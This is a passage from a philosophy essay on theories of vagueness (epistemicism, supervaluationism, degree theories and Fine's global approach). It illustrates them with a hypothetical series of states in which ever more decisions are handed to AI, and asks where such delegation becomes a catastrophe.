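Words get their meanings largely from how people use them, and nobody has ever used "meaningful influence" in a way that separates state 49 from state 50. Wright asks what in our attitudes, intentions or practices could settle that "tall" starts to apply at exactly 5 feet 10 and 13/31 inches. He considers the lack of an answer epistemicism's most basic fault. People who use "water" without knowing what water really is still mean it to stand for whatever that substance turns out to be, and they have some idea of how to investigate it. But nobody who says "tall" intends to leave its boundary to some hidden fact.

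Williamson accepts that meaning depends on use and on speakers' surroundings, but says that "there is no algorithm for calculating the former from the latter". In *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, Williamson (1996) replies to Wright that understanding what we say does not reveal whether it is true. This would explain how usage could fix a boundary that nobody can find, but not how usage would put the boundary at 49/50 rather than 48/49.

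Usage might also be evenly balanced for and against applying a word. Williamson answers that falsehood is the default, so a word does not apply to something unless usage does enough to make it apply. For delegation, the result seems to depend on which word we start with. If usage leaves it undecided whether "catastrophe" applies to state 50, then by default state 50 is not a catastrophe. But if usage leaves it undecided whether people in state 50 have "meaningful influence" or any realistic prospect of it, then by default they have neither, and state 50 is a catastrophe.

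Williamson accepts the default even for words that people leave incomplete on purpose. Suppose someone stipulates that "dommal" applies to all dogs and to no non-mammals, and says no more. On his view, a cat is not a dommal. Wright compares this with a hiring committee that agrees to interview Jones, agrees not to interview anyone without a doctorate, and adjourns. It would be odd to conclude that Dr Smith will not be on the shortlist. Negotiators who listed some transfers of power to AI as catastrophic and others as harmless, and put off the rest until next year, would presumably also think they had left those remaining cases undecided.

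Sorensen avoids some of this difficulty. As Hawthorne describes Sorensen's version, nothing in the world makes truths about borderline cases true. Sorensen therefore does not need a fact about usage to fix the cut-off at 49/50, but he has to accept that the cut-off is there even though nothing fixes it.

MacFarlane (2019), in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, bases a related objection on how people communicate. Speakers intend their listeners to recognise what they are asserting. A hidden boundary does not by itself prevent this. A listener can understand "the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building" without knowing either height, and might likewise understand "George is tall" to mean that George is above the threshold for tallness, whatever it is.

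Epistemicism faces the problem that speakers can move the threshold. Shown eleven apples between 52 and 92 millimetres across, one person might ask for "the large apple", meaning the biggest, while another might ask for "a few of the large apples". Neither misuses the word. The threshold would therefore have to depend on what the speaker has in mind, but speakers hardly ever have an exact threshold in mind for listeners to recognise. An epistemicist could reply that a definition of "catastrophe" leaves speakers less freedom than they have with "large". But the definition used here contains the word "meaningful", and a minister and a union leader could set different standards for what is meaningful without either misusing the word.

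MacFarlane concludes that a conversation only sets limits within which the threshold may fall, and that inside those limits speakers are making a decision rather than discovering a fact. As evidence, he notes that people say of a middling apple "we could count it as large", and that "it might be large" would sound odd. The same test gives a different result for delegation, since "this might already be a catastrophe" would sound natural in state 50. That may be because people who face a vague case like this in real life are usually also missing some of the facts.

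MacFarlane agrees with the epistemicists that giving up bivalence does not get rid of hidden boundaries. If some statements are neither true nor false, there is still an unknown boundary between the last state in which "this is not a catastrophe" is true and the first in which it is neither true nor false. If truth comes in degrees, there is an unknown boundary between complete truth and slightly less. Anyone who rejects epistemicism only because they find hidden boundaries incredible should therefore reject many of its rivals too.

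### Scattering the catastrophes

In *Vagueness: Two Myths* (*Organon F*, 2026), Watson tries to make epistemicism easier to believe. He keeps bivalence but denies that epistemicists must believe in a single sharp border or dismiss the intuition that tiny changes make no difference.

In his view, experience supports only loose principles of tolerance, such as "speeds a tiny bit different from a fast one are still fast". Like "dogs bark", this principle allows exceptions, so a conclusion reached by applying it a hundred times in a row is unreliable. An epistemicist can agree that one more transfer to AI generally does not turn a harmless state into a catastrophe.

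Another of Watson's principles looks less safe: if you are justified in believing that something is only slightly different from a fast speed, you are justified in believing that it is fast too. Applied to delegation, this principle would extend the justified belief that state 0 is not a catastrophe all the way to state 100. To prevent this, Watson would have to deny that people can combine a justified belief about one state with the obvious fact that the next is very similar.

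Watson describes a wall that fades from black to white and consists of infinitely small dots to show how there could be truth values without a border. Every dot is either black or white, yet no line separates the black dots from the white ones. He thinks the cases to which a vague word applies are scattered in the same way, densely at one end of the borderline region and thinly at the other. He would expect this if meaning depends on use, because people use vague words erratically in borderline cases.

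Unlike the wall, which has infinitely many points, the delegation series has 101 states, so it still has a first catastrophe. Scattering only adds more crossings after that one. For example, state 44 might be a catastrophe, states 45 and 46 not, and state 47 a catastrophe again. Giving AI one more kind of decision could then end a catastrophe.

A single society moving through the series could not leave a catastrophe after entering it, because a catastrophe is permanent by definition. The proposal could work only if the states described separate societies, and even then a society could avoid counting as a catastrophe by having given up slightly more.

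### A sharp boundary without a cliff in value

If one step crosses into catastrophe, it may seem that this step must do enormously more harm than the steps on either side. Hawthorne discusses a similar worry with an example from Schoenfield. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, so by classical logic there are two lengths of time, a nanosecond apart, such that he may look away for one but not for the other. The philosopher Cristian Constantinescu objects that it would be unjust to praise Darryl in one case and blame him in the other. The objection rests on three claims that cannot all be true:

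- Permissible and impermissible acts deserve very different reactions.
- Some permissible and impermissible acts are almost exactly alike.
- Acts that are almost exactly alike deserve almost the same reaction.

Constantinescu would give up the second claim, and epistemicism with it. Hawthorne points out that the second claim follows from ordinary logic and the clear cases, whether or not one accepts epistemicism, so he would give up one of the other claims.

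To make the choice more precise, Hawthorne imagines a series of possible worlds that differ by smooth physical changes. Their moral value either changes smoothly too or drops abruptly somewhere. A creature's death seems an obvious place for an abrupt drop, especially if it was the last creature alive, but the line between life and death is vague. On the epistemicist view, "death" picks out one precise moment, and it would have picked out a slightly earlier or later one if people had used the word slightly differently. If nothing else distinguishes that moment from its neighbours, Hawthorne finds it more plausible that value declines smoothly.

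Hawthorne gives a lighter example of someone who has always wanted a fantastic kitchen and improves an ordinary one over many years. At some point, a small improvement makes it fantastic. The owner might later regret missing that moment, thinking it called for a sudden increase in pride. Hawthorne doubts that it did, because how much pride the kitchen deserves does not seem to depend on exactly where usage happens to draw the line for "fantastic".

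Someone could object that "catastrophe" is different because the word's purpose is to mark a terrible loss. Hawthorne considers a defence of this kind for words like "evil". It requires the meanings of the word and the scale to shift together. If usage had put the cut-off for "catastrophe" between 52 and 53, people would also have meant something slightly different by "how bad", and the sharp jump in badness on their scale would have been there too. This defence is coherent, but it makes the special badness of the step from 49 to 50 depend on how people happen to use a word.

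A cliff would be more plausible if the word marked a natural division in the world. Many philosophers think that "conscious" marks one, and that small changes in usage would not change what it refers to. A causal tipping point might be another. But ignorance of its exact location would then not be vagueness in Williamson's sense, since slightly different usage would not have moved it.

Hawthorne favours smooth change in many cases but says he has no conclusive argument for it, and he leaves open that some moral words mark cliffs. He adds that these cliffs may be smaller than they look. If Darryl only just acts permissibly, he has still taken a risk, because for all he knows he is acting wrongly. If he only just acts impermissibly, he does not know that he is. He deserves little praise in either case, and in the second he deserves less blame than someone who knowingly neglects a child.

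The delegation series moves in steps, but we can add smaller ones between them, for example by letting AI set 1% of bus fares, then 2%, and so on. If value falls evenly from 100 in state 0 to 0 in state 100, state 49 is worth 51 and state 50 is worth 50. The step into catastrophe then lowers value by one point, like every other step.

Value could also fall smoothly but steeply, as the chance of recovery does on the logistic curve. Most of the loss might come between states 70 and 75, as AI systems take over the courts and the food supply and people lose their last protection against mistreatment. For anyone setting limits by expected value, that stretch would matter more than the hidden point where the word "catastrophe" starts to apply.

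## Supervaluationism: a range of states with no settled answer

Epistemicists need usage to determine one of the twenty possible cut-offs, but they cannot say how. Supervaluationists think that the way people use "catastrophe" rules out a line at state 10 or state 90 but leaves every line from 40/41 to 59/60 open, and that no hidden fact determines which is correct.

The philosopher Kit Fine gave this view its classic statement. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, describes vagueness as "deficiency of meaning". He makes up a word, "nice", which applies to every number above 15 and to no number below 13. The definition leaves out 13, 14 and 15. People could later decide that 14 is nice without taking back any of the definition, so they would be extending the word's meaning and not replacing it. (Williamson would presumably say that 14 is not nice, by default, as he says that a cat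 is not a "dommal".)

Ordinary words have no such definitions, but usage limits them in a similar way. Williams's survey chapter *Vagueness* gives the example of "bald". People apply the word to clear cases, withhold it from clear non-cases, and assume that anyone with less hair than a bald person is also bald. A sharpening is an admissible way of making a vague word precise, meaning one that respects all of this usage.

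The delegation series has only twenty sharpenings, one for each possible cut-off, because if one state is a catastrophe, so is every later state. If each of the 19 borderline states could be classified independently, there would be 2^19, or 524,288, sharpenings, and most of them would include a point where one more transfer to AI ends a catastrophe.

On Fine's 1975 theory, a statement is true if it is true on every sharpening and false if it is false on every sharpening. Otherwise it is indeterminate.

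| Statement | Sharpenings on which it is true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State 40 is a catastrophe | 0 of 20 | False |
| State 41 is a catastrophe | 1 of 20 | Indeterminate |
| State 50 is a catastrophe | 10 of 20 | Indeterminate |
| State 60 is a catastrophe | 20 of 20 | True |
| State 50 is a catastrophe and state 51 is not | 0 of 20 | False |
| State 50 is not a catastrophe and state 51 is | 1 of 20 | Indeterminate |
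| Some state is the last that is not a catastrophe | 20 of 20 | True |

"State 50 is a catastrophe" is true on the ten sharpenings from 40/41 to 49/50 and false on the ten from 50/51 to 59/60. Someone who gives the same warning in state 70 does not have to say which sharpening they mean, because the warning is true on all of them. Fine regards this as a rule against pedantry, since people need not choose a precise meaning when the choice would make no difference.

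### Connections between borderline cases

A simpler theory adds a third truth value, indefinite, and works out the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. Fine argues against this theory with the example of a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because pink and red exclude each other. But "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" only repeats an indefinite statement, so it is indefinite. Both compounds join two indefinite statements, so no three-valued truth table for "and" can give both results.

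The delegation series follows the same pattern. "State 50 is a catastrophe" and "state 51 is a catastrophe" are both indeterminate, and so are their negations. Yet "state 50 is a catastrophe and state 51 is not" is false, while "state 50 is not a catastrophe and state 51 is" is indeterminate. Under existing usage, people may call state 45 a catastrophe or deny that state 55 is one, but they may not do both.

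Fine calls such links penumbral connections. Some hold between different words, such as "red" and "pink". Williamson's default rule gave opposite verdicts on state 50, depending on whether it was applied to "catastrophe" or "meaningful influence". Penumbral connections help here because, on a supervaluationist account, every sharpening has to make both expressions precise together. So on every sharpening, the last state in which people have meaningful influence, or a realistic prospect of it, is also the last state that is not a catastrophe.

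### How the paradox fails

Premise 2 of the paradox combines 100 statements of the form "if state n is not a catastrophe, then state n + 1 is not a catastrophe". Eighty of them are true on every sharpening, because both states are clearly catastrophes or both clearly are not. Each of the other twenty, from n = 40 to n = 59, is true on 19 sharpenings and false on one. None of the 100 statements is false on every sharpening, so none counts as false. Premise 2 as a whole is still false, because each sharpening makes exactly one of the statements false.

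Taken one step at a time, the reasoning is sound as far as state 40. The next step relies on "if state 40 is not a catastrophe, then state 41 is not", which fails on the sharpening that puts the cut-off at 40/41. "State 41 is not a catastrophe" is therefore true on only 19 sharpenings. Each further step loses one more, until "state 60 is not a catastrophe" is true on none. (Some philosophers read such proportions as degrees of truth.)

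### Whether this is epistemicism under another name

Supervaluationists accept the sentence "There is a last state that is not a catastrophe." Epistemicists accept it too, and many people find it the hardest part of epistemicism to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry about whether supervaluationists are being honest in accepting it, because they tend to add that of course they do not mean there really is a sharp threshold, which sounds like asserting something and then taking it back.

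But a general statement can be true even if no particular case makes it true. Suppose a novelist gives her detective one brother, who is not a twin, and never mentions his age. In the story, it is true that he is either older or younger than the detective, but neither "he is older" nor "he is younger" is true. Rereading the book won't provide an answer, because the novelist never settled the question. Supervaluationists think the last safe state is like the brother's age.

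Williamson, an epistemicist, allows that a being with greater powers could know where the cut-off lies. Supervaluationists think there is no such fact to know, so the being could report only that usage leaves twenty places open. The two theories may also call for different degrees of confidence. An epistemicist in state 50 could reasonably think it 50% likely that the catastrophe has begun. Williams mentions an argument that, if supervaluationism is right, people should have zero confidence in both a statement they know to be borderline and its negation.

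The complaint does point to a drawback in how supervaluationists use the word "true". "State 50 is a catastrophe or state 50 is not a catastrophe" is true on all twenty sharpenings, yet supervaluationists deny that either half is true. They therefore have to give up the idea that calling a statement true adds nothing to making the statement, an idea that Williamson's argument for bivalence relies on.

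The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott doubts that borderline statements lack a truth value. In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997), he contrasts them with the cry "Help!", which is clearly neither true nor false. Nobody wonders whether "Help!" is true, but people do wonder whether a borderline statement is. He therefore thinks that calling such a statement "not true" claims too much, and he would say only that its truth is unclear. By that standard, a minister in state 50 who said that the catastrophe had begun might be speaking inappropriately, but nobody could correct her by saying that her statement was not true.

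Fine himself later turned against the theory, partly because it poorly explains why people reject cut-offs. In *The possibility of vagueness*, Fine (2015) considers the suggestion that people confuse a false claim with a true one. Applied to delegation, the false claim is that no state is the last safe one, and the true claim is that no state is definitely the last safe one. Fine thinks this error is too gross for people to keep making once it has been pointed out, and he notes that they do not make it elsewhere. If Herbert is borderline bald and Tim is borderline thin, "Herbert is bald and Tim is thin" is not definitely true, but nobody feels inclined to deny it. If people do not silently add "definitely" there, it is hard to see why they would do so when they deny that a heap, or a catastrophe, has a sharp boundary.

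### Where the penumbra begins

Supervaluationism replaces one sharp line with two. MacFarlane raised this problem for any theory on which some statements are neither true nor false. State 40 is safe on all twenty sharpenings, while state 41, the first borderline state, is a catastrophe on one of them. The second line falls between states 59 and 60. People who could not believe that setting bus fares made the difference between safety and catastrophe are unlikely to find it easier to believe that it made the difference between clear and unclear safety.

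The word "admissible" is itself vague. It is not admissible to sharpen "tall" so that it applies to everyone over four feet, but no exact height marks where the admissible cut-offs begin. Similarly, if a cut-off between 40 and 41 is admissible, it seems arbitrary to forbid one between 39 and 40. The series, with its tidy boundaries, leaves out this higher-order vagueness.

Philosophers often discuss this range with a definiteness operator, the word "definitely" in front of a statement. In the supervaluationist version, "definitely, state n is a catastrophe" is true if state n is a catastrophe on every sharpening. Crispin Wright used such an operator to restate the intuition that there is no sharp line. On his proposal, people should deny that a state that is definitely not a catastrophe is ever next to one that definitely is. That denial is correct in the series, where states 40 and 60 are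 twenty steps apart.

Wright's version doesn't lead to the paradox either. If state 0 is definitely not a catastrophe, it follows only that state 1 is not definitely a catastrophe. This conclusion is weaker than the premise, so the argument can't continue to state 2.

But the paradox comes back for "definitely" itself.

1. State 0 is definitely not a catastrophe.
2. For every n from 0 to 99, if state n is definitely not a catastrophe, then state n + 1 is definitely not a catastrophe.
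3. Therefore, state 100 is definitely not a catastrophe.

The second premise is about as tempting as the original. Rejecting it gives the sharp line at 40/41. To avoid that line, one can repeat Wright's move with two operators and claim only that no definitely definitely safe state is next to one that is definitely not definitely safe, where "safe" means "not a catastrophe". The same question then arises about "definitely definitely", and so on.

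Endicott argues that this regress eventually produces a sharp line. His argument uses a continuous scale, but a shorter version works for the delegation series. The sequence begins with the last state that is definitely not a catastrophe, which is state 40, then moves to the last that is definitely definitely not one, and so on. The state numbers can never rise, because whatever is definitely definitely so is also definitely so. They also cannot go below 0, so they can fall at most forty times. If they stop falling at 36, then state 36 is clear at every level and state 37 is not, so there is a sharp line between them.

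On a continuous scale the numbers could keep falling forever, for example from 40 to 38, 37, 36.5 and 36.25, but they would still approach a limit, which is 36 in this example. The only other possibility is that at some level no state qualifies, not even state 0, in which AI decides nothing. Endicott sees no point in a theory that makes it indeterminate, at some remote level, whether a man of seven foot six is tall.

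"Definitely" also disrupts a classical rule of inference. If a statement is true on every sharpening, so is the same statement with "definitely" in front, so supervaluationists can infer "definitely, state 50 is a catastrophe" from "state 50 is a catastrophe". Classical logic would then let them infer the denial of the premise from the denial of the conclusion, but supervaluationism does not. The fact that state 50 is not definitely a catastrophe does not show that it is not a catastrophe. A committee that confused the two claims could declare state 50 safe when it had found only that its status was uncertain.

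### Two replies

Rosanna Keefe, who defended supervaluationism in a 2000 book, replies that talk of sharpenings is itself vague. As Williams explains her position, a supervaluationist who describes the sharpenings in ordinary language will also regard the boundary between sharpenings and other readings as vague. There may then be no settled answer to whether 39/40 is an admissible cut-off, or therefore to whether state 40 is borderline. If so, the number twenty is only a convenient simplification.

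The treatment of the paradox still works, because Premise 2 is false on every reading with a cut-off, no matter exactly which of those readings are admissible. Statements about the edges of the penumbra do depend on which readings are admissible, so they become unclear. In 1975, Fine saw two options. Either the language used to describe vagueness becomes precise at some level, or the set of admissible readings is "intrinsically vague". Endicott thinks taking the second option means conceding that supervaluationists cannot give a precise account of vague language.

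That is a fair description, but it may not be much of an objection. The philosopher David Lewis once defended a different theory by saying that he rested "an unfixed distinction upon a swaying foundation", and that the two swayed together. A supervaluationist can likewise explain one vague word with another, as dictionaries do. The practical drawback is that the theory can't be used to calculate where the clear cases end.

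Other philosophers deny that "borderline" has borderline cases of its own. Diana Raffman points out that speakers don't normally talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness answer that people rarely repeat "million" or "know" either, because the results are confusing, even though they are meaningful. They add that "borderline" behaves like any other vague word, since one can build a sorites argument with it.

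Wright once proposed that the last definitely red patch in a series of colour patches is the last one that everybody calls red. Suppose a thousand citizens judged each state of the delegation series, and all called state 40 safe but one called state 41 a catastrophe. By this test, state 40 would be the last clearly safe state. Mark Sainsbury objected that nobody has to align their usage with "the maverick who first breaks ranks". A different thousand citizens would probably also split at a different state.

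Wright and Endicott both question whether definite borderline cases exist at all. Sainsbury suggested that a sixteen-year-old is a clear borderline case of "child". Endicott replies that a competent speaker might be unsure whether a sixteen-year-old is borderline or simply not a child, whereas no competent speaker is unsure about a four-year-old. He contrasts "child" with an invented word that applies to people under 17, does not apply to people of 18 or over, and has no rule for 17-year-olds. Everyone can see exactly which cases the invented word leaves open. If "catastrophe" is more like "child", then even state 50 may not be a definite borderline case.

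### Stopping at the last clear case

A cautious parliament might try to avoid the problem by making it a rule to stop delegating at the last state that is clearly not a catastrophe. In the tidy version of the series, that is state 40.

Endicott examines a similar rule for judges. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that courts could remove the effects of vagueness by applying a vague law only to the indisputable core of its language. A law against sacrilegious contracts, for instance, would apply only if it was true that a contract was sacrilegious. Endicott answers that the core has no sharp boundary. It may be unclear whether a contract is clearly sacrilegious, and "clearly sacrilegious" need not even be less vague than "sacrilegious".

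He tests the point by imagining a million rave organisers on trial for disobeying an order to turn off their music, under a British law about music that causes serious distress to local people. Their concerts are identical except that each is imperceptibly quieter than the one before. The first tormented the whole of Shropshire, and the last consisted of one man playing "Greensleeves" on his Walkman. The judge is Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary judge of unlimited ability, who must treat like cases alike. Hercules has to convict or acquit each organiser, so somewhere in the series he will convict one and acquit the next for materially the same conduct.

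More evidence would not help Hercules much. He might learn that one concert was the last to raise adrenalin to a certain level in a certain share of the neighbours. Endicott says that this fact could not justify the difference between a conviction and an acquittal, since it would be more or less an accident that the next concert fell just short. Because Hercules has to decide, he has a good reason to choose some concert as the quietest rave, but no reason to think that the law required that one.

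The same argument applies to the parliament, although this is an inference from Endicott's legal example. State 0 is clearly safe, and one more kind of decision never seems to turn a clearly safe state into an unclear one, so members who follow the rule step by step may never find a place to stop. If they write "state 38" into the law instead, they will have a workable limit. They could defend having a limit and its approximate position, but they could not show that the meaning of "clearly not a catastrophe" required 38 rather than 37.

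The argument does not undermine one use of the rule. Suppose sensible people could put the last clearly safe state anywhere from 36 to 44. A parliament that made the most generous honest choice would stop at 44, sixteen states short of the first clear catastrophe. If its rule were instead to stop at the last state that was not a catastrophe, an equally generous choice might take it to 59. Asking for clear cases still leaves the line vague, but it moves the vagueness to a range where mistakes do less harm.

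It also matters who has to show that a case is clear. Another legal philosopher, David Lyons, held that in an unclear case the defendant should presumably win. Endicott imagines a sale of goods on the borderline of "satisfactory quality". A buyer who has paid in advance has to sue for a refund, while a buyer who has not paid waits for the seller to sue. If the person suing always lost, the same goods would count as satisfactory when the buyer sued and unsatisfactory when the seller did. A law on delegation could go wrong in the same way. A ministry that had to ask permission before handing over a decision would lose every unclear case, while one that handed it over first and waited for a challenge would win. Legislators can prevent this by saying which side unclear cases favour, though it will sometimes be unclear whether a case is unclear.

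### Indeterminacy in the series as a whole

All of these difficulties start from the assumption that particular states are borderline. In *Vagueness: A Global Approach*, Fine (2020) abandons that assumption, along with the theory he made famous in 1975. He now thinks that vagueness belongs only to a range of cases, never to a single case. His 2015 paper compares this to a row of stepping stones, which can be uneven although no stone is uneven on its own.

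To apply his argument to the delegation series, imagine a complete list that answers yes or no to "is this a catastrophe?" for each of the 101 states. A list is wrong if it gets a clear case wrong or has a "no" after a "yes". That leaves twenty lists, one for each sharpening. A supervaluationist says one of them is right, though it is not true of any particular list that it is the right one. Fine says all twenty are wrong, because each draws a sharp line and the series has none.

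This is impossible in classical logic, where some list must be right. Fine therefore changes the logic. He never denies that a particular state either is or is not a catastrophe, because that would be a contradiction. He denies only the statement that joins all 101 of these claims with "and".

Fine shows that this is consistent by considering speakers who do not contradict each other. Suppose Carla says that state 49 is not a catastrophe and leaves state 50 open, while David says that state 50 is a catastrophe and leaves state 49 open. Fine treats their ways of speaking as compatible, although nobody may adopt both at once, since that would draw a sharp line between 49 and 50. On his account, to deny a statement is to disagree with everyone who makes it. Carla does not disagree with David, so she cannot deny that state 50 is a catastrophe, and she does not assert it either. David likewise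 has no verdict on state 49.

Fine also uses this to answer the paradox. He accepts that it is never the case that state n is safe and state n + 1 is a catastrophe. But he denies that this and "state 49 is safe" together imply "state 50 is safe". Carla objects to anyone who asserts both that one state is safe and that the next is a catastrophe, but not to David, who asserts only one of these.

The parliament that has to vote yes or no after every transfer will therefore misuse the word, whatever pattern its votes follow. The members ought to withhold judgement at some state, but they don't have to do so at any particular one. Sorensen, in a review of the book, compares this to the bubble in a spirit level, which people can move but can't get rid of. Two parliaments could withhold judgement at different states without either making a mistake.

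If Fine is right, the question of where the penumbra begins has no answer because it rests on an error. In his view, people who get into difficulty during a forced march make things worse by inventing a third verdict, "borderline", alongside "yes" and "no". Neighbouring states seem too similar to deserve different verdicts of any kind, so members who have voted no on one state can't move to "borderline" on the next and must vote no again. If withholding judgement is not a verdict, they can stop voting without claiming that the new state differs in status from the last.

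Williamson, who also reviewed the book, thinks Fine's logic gives up too much. Suppose you know that Janet will be at a party, and a reliable source tells you that Janet and John will not both be there. In Fine's logic you cannot deduce that John will stay away. Fine can partly answer this, because the inference becomes valid once you add that John either will or will not be there, which is usually safe to assume about parties. But people would still have to check for vagueness before drawing very simple conclusions, and vagueness is nearly everywhere.

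Williamson also argues that indeterminacy returns for single objects. A patch between red and orange can be indeterminate in Fine's logic if one considers both colours together, which looks much like an ordinary borderline case. Fine also has to exclude "definitely" from his language, because its natural definition would bring back local borderline cases. Linguists have to account for that word, and legislators who want to stop at the last "clearly" safe state depend on a similar one. On Fine's view they could still fix a stopping point, as Sorensen says officials should, but the rule would come from administrative needs, not from the meaning of "catastrophe".

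## Degree theories: catastrophe as more or less true

Supervaluationists count both "state 41 is a catastrophe" and "state 59 is a catastrophe" as indeterminate, although most people would agree with the second much more readily. Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, and that the second sentence is truer than the first.

The simplest way to apply this to the delegation series is to let the degree of truth rise evenly across the penumbra. "State n is a catastrophe" then has degree (n − 40)/20 for n from 40 to 60, which is 0.05 for state 41, 0.5 for state 50 and 0.95 for state 59. The degree is 0 before state 40 and 1 after state 60. The meaning of "catastrophe" doesn't require an even rise, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

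Degree theorists also need rules for compound statements. The best-known rules come from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, whose system belongs to a family now called fuzzy logics.

- "Not A" has a degree of 1 minus the degree of A.
- "A and B" has the lower of the two degrees.
- "A or B" has the higher of the two.
- "If A, then B" has degree 1 if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise it falls short of 1 by as much as B falls short of A.

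If every statement has degree 0 or 1, these rules give the same results as classical logic.

### How the paradox fails

"State 40 is not a catastrophe" has degree 1 and "state 41 is not a catastrophe" has degree 0.95, so the conditional that leads from one to the other has degree 0.95. All twenty conditionals between state 40 and state 60 have this degree, because the degree of "not a catastrophe" falls by 0.05 at each step. The other eighty have degree 1, because their two halves are equally true. A parliament that goes through the series therefore never meets a step that looks clearly wrong.

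The small losses still add up. If A has degree a and "if A, then B" has degree c, the rules guarantee only that B has a degree of at least a + c − 1. The degree of the parliament's conclusion falls from 1 to 0.95 at the first doubtful step, to 0.9 at the second, and to 0 at the twentieth, where the parliament falsely concludes that state 60 is not a catastrophe.

On the usual rule for "every", a general statement is as true as its least true instance, so premise 2 of the paradox has degree 0.95 and its denial has degree 0.05. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, counts this in favour of degree theories. Someone with 50 million dollars is rich and someone with one dollar is not, and people want to accept both claims without accepting that a single dollar makes the difference. Classical logic rules this out because a premise that leads to an absurdity must be false, but in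 a degree theory the absurdity shows only that the premise is less than fully true.

But these rules still make the claim that there is a cut-off half true, though almost nobody can believe it. "Some state is not a catastrophe and the next one is" works like a very long "or", so it is exactly as true as its truest instance. That instance lies in the middle, where both halves are about half true, and its degree is 0.5. In classical logic the claim would be equivalent to the denial of premise 2, but in Łukasiewicz's logic the two can have different degrees.

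Degree theories also create a problem for ordinary reasoning, as Keefe (2021) explains in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*. Suppose an argument is valid only if its conclusion is never less true than its least true premise. "State 50 is not a catastrophe" has degree 0.5, and "if state 50 is not a catastrophe, then state 56 is not" has degree 0.7. The conclusion, that state 56 is not a catastrophe, has degree 0.2, which is lower than either premise. So *modus ponens*, perhaps the most basic rule of inference, is invalid. A degree theorist can keep it valid by requiring only that wholly true premises lead to wholly true conclusions, but this gives no guidance about premises that are merely close to true.

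### Edgington's degrees

Edgington (1997) tried to provide that guidance in *Vagueness by degrees*. She proposed that degrees of closeness to clear truth, which she called verities, behave like probabilities.

Keefe introduces the idea with the paradox of the preface. A careful author believes every sentence in her book but admits in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. This is reasonable, because slight doubts about thousands of sentences add up to a large doubt about the whole. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion (1 minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. Ten premises with a probability of 0.9 each can lead to a conclusion with a probability of 0.

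Edgington showed that verities obey the same rule. To apply it to the delegation series, we can write each step as "it is not the case that state n is safe and state n + 1 is a catastrophe", where "safe" again means "not a catastrophe". Between states 40 and 60, each of the twenty steps falls short of clear truth by 0.05. The argument is valid and each step is nearly true, but the twenty shortfalls add up to 1, which is just enough to allow a clearly false conclusion. If an argument starts from a clearly true premise and has only two such steps, its conclusion has a verity of at least 0.9, so short arguments remain fairly reliable.

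(The wording of the steps matters. One could instead read "if state n is safe, then state n + 1 is safe" as the verity that the second half would have if people counted the first as definitely true. The step from state 50 would then get 0.9, the step from state 58 only 0.5, and the step from state 59 would get 0, because state 60 is a clear catastrophe whatever people decide about state 59. Keefe notes that Edgington does not commit herself to this reading.)

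Verities also differ from Łukasiewicz's degrees in how they treat "and". The verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if people decided to count A as definitely true. If they decided that state 50 was a catastrophe, they would have to say the same of state 51, in which AI decides even more. "State 51 is not a catastrophe" would then have a verity of 0, so the verity of "state 50 is a catastrophe and state 51 is not" is 0.5 × 0 = 0. If they decided instead that state 50 was safe, only states 51 to 59 would remain borderline. "State 51 is a catastrophe" would have a verity of 0.1, because state 51 would be the least catastrophic of these, so the verity of "state 50 is safe and state 51 is a catastrophe" is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

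The table compares both sets of degrees with the number of sharpenings on which each statement is true.

| Statement | Łukasiewicz | Edgington | Sharpenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 50 is a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 of 20 |
| State 50 is a catastrophe and state 51 is not | 0.45 | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| State 50 is not a catastrophe and state 51 is | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 of 20 |
| State 50 is a catastrophe and state 50 is not | 0.5 | 0 | 0 of 20 |
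| State 50 is a catastrophe or state 50 is not | 0.5 | 1 | 20 of 20 |
| Some state is safe and the next is a catastrophe | 0.5 | 1 | 20 of 20 |

The second row is the most damaging for Łukasiewicz's rules. A degree theorist can defend the fourth row by pointing out that people say "it is and it isn't" of borderline cases. People don't say anything like the second row, which would require that handing one more kind of decision to AI had ended a catastrophe. Yet the rules assign it a value of 0.45, making it nearly as true as the claim that state 50 is a catastrophe.

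Edgington's theory gives better results, but it assigns premise 2 as a whole a verity of 0, so near-truth cannot explain why people find the premise so convincing. She replies that the long argument with its many separate steps is the basic one, and that people understand the general premise through those steps. Keefe doubts this. Hardly anyone has considered the step from state 46 to state 47. People accept it because they already think that one more kind of decision is too little to matter, and that thought supports the general premise directly.

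### Verities and sharpenings

Edgington's column matches the last one in every row because proportions of sharpenings, like verities, behave like probabilities. With twenty equally weighted sharpenings, the proportion on which state n is a catastrophe is also (n − 40)/20. According to Keefe, Edgington suggests using such proportions to help understand verities.

Theorists who agree on the numbers can still disagree about what they measure. For a supervaluationist, a statement that is true on 19 of 20 sharpenings is still neither true nor false, and 0.95 is only the proportion of sharpenings on which it is true. Keefe, who is a supervaluationist, thinks these proportions are of little use in reasoning, because the main advice is to rely on premises that are true on every sharpening. Edgington does not call her verities degrees of truth either. She suggests that verities and classical truth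 values are compatible descriptions of the same phenomenon. The chapter *Verities and truth-values* rejects this suggestion, arguing that classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how the two descriptions are related.

It is also unclear what makes a verity 0.5 rather than 0.6. Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington does not explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. They try to derive both from a spatial model of how concepts relate to one another. Supervaluationists who want to use proportions face a similar problem, since they must decide whether a cut-off at 40/41 deserves as much weight as one at 49/50. The even weights used here are an assumption.

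### Smith's case for degrees of truth

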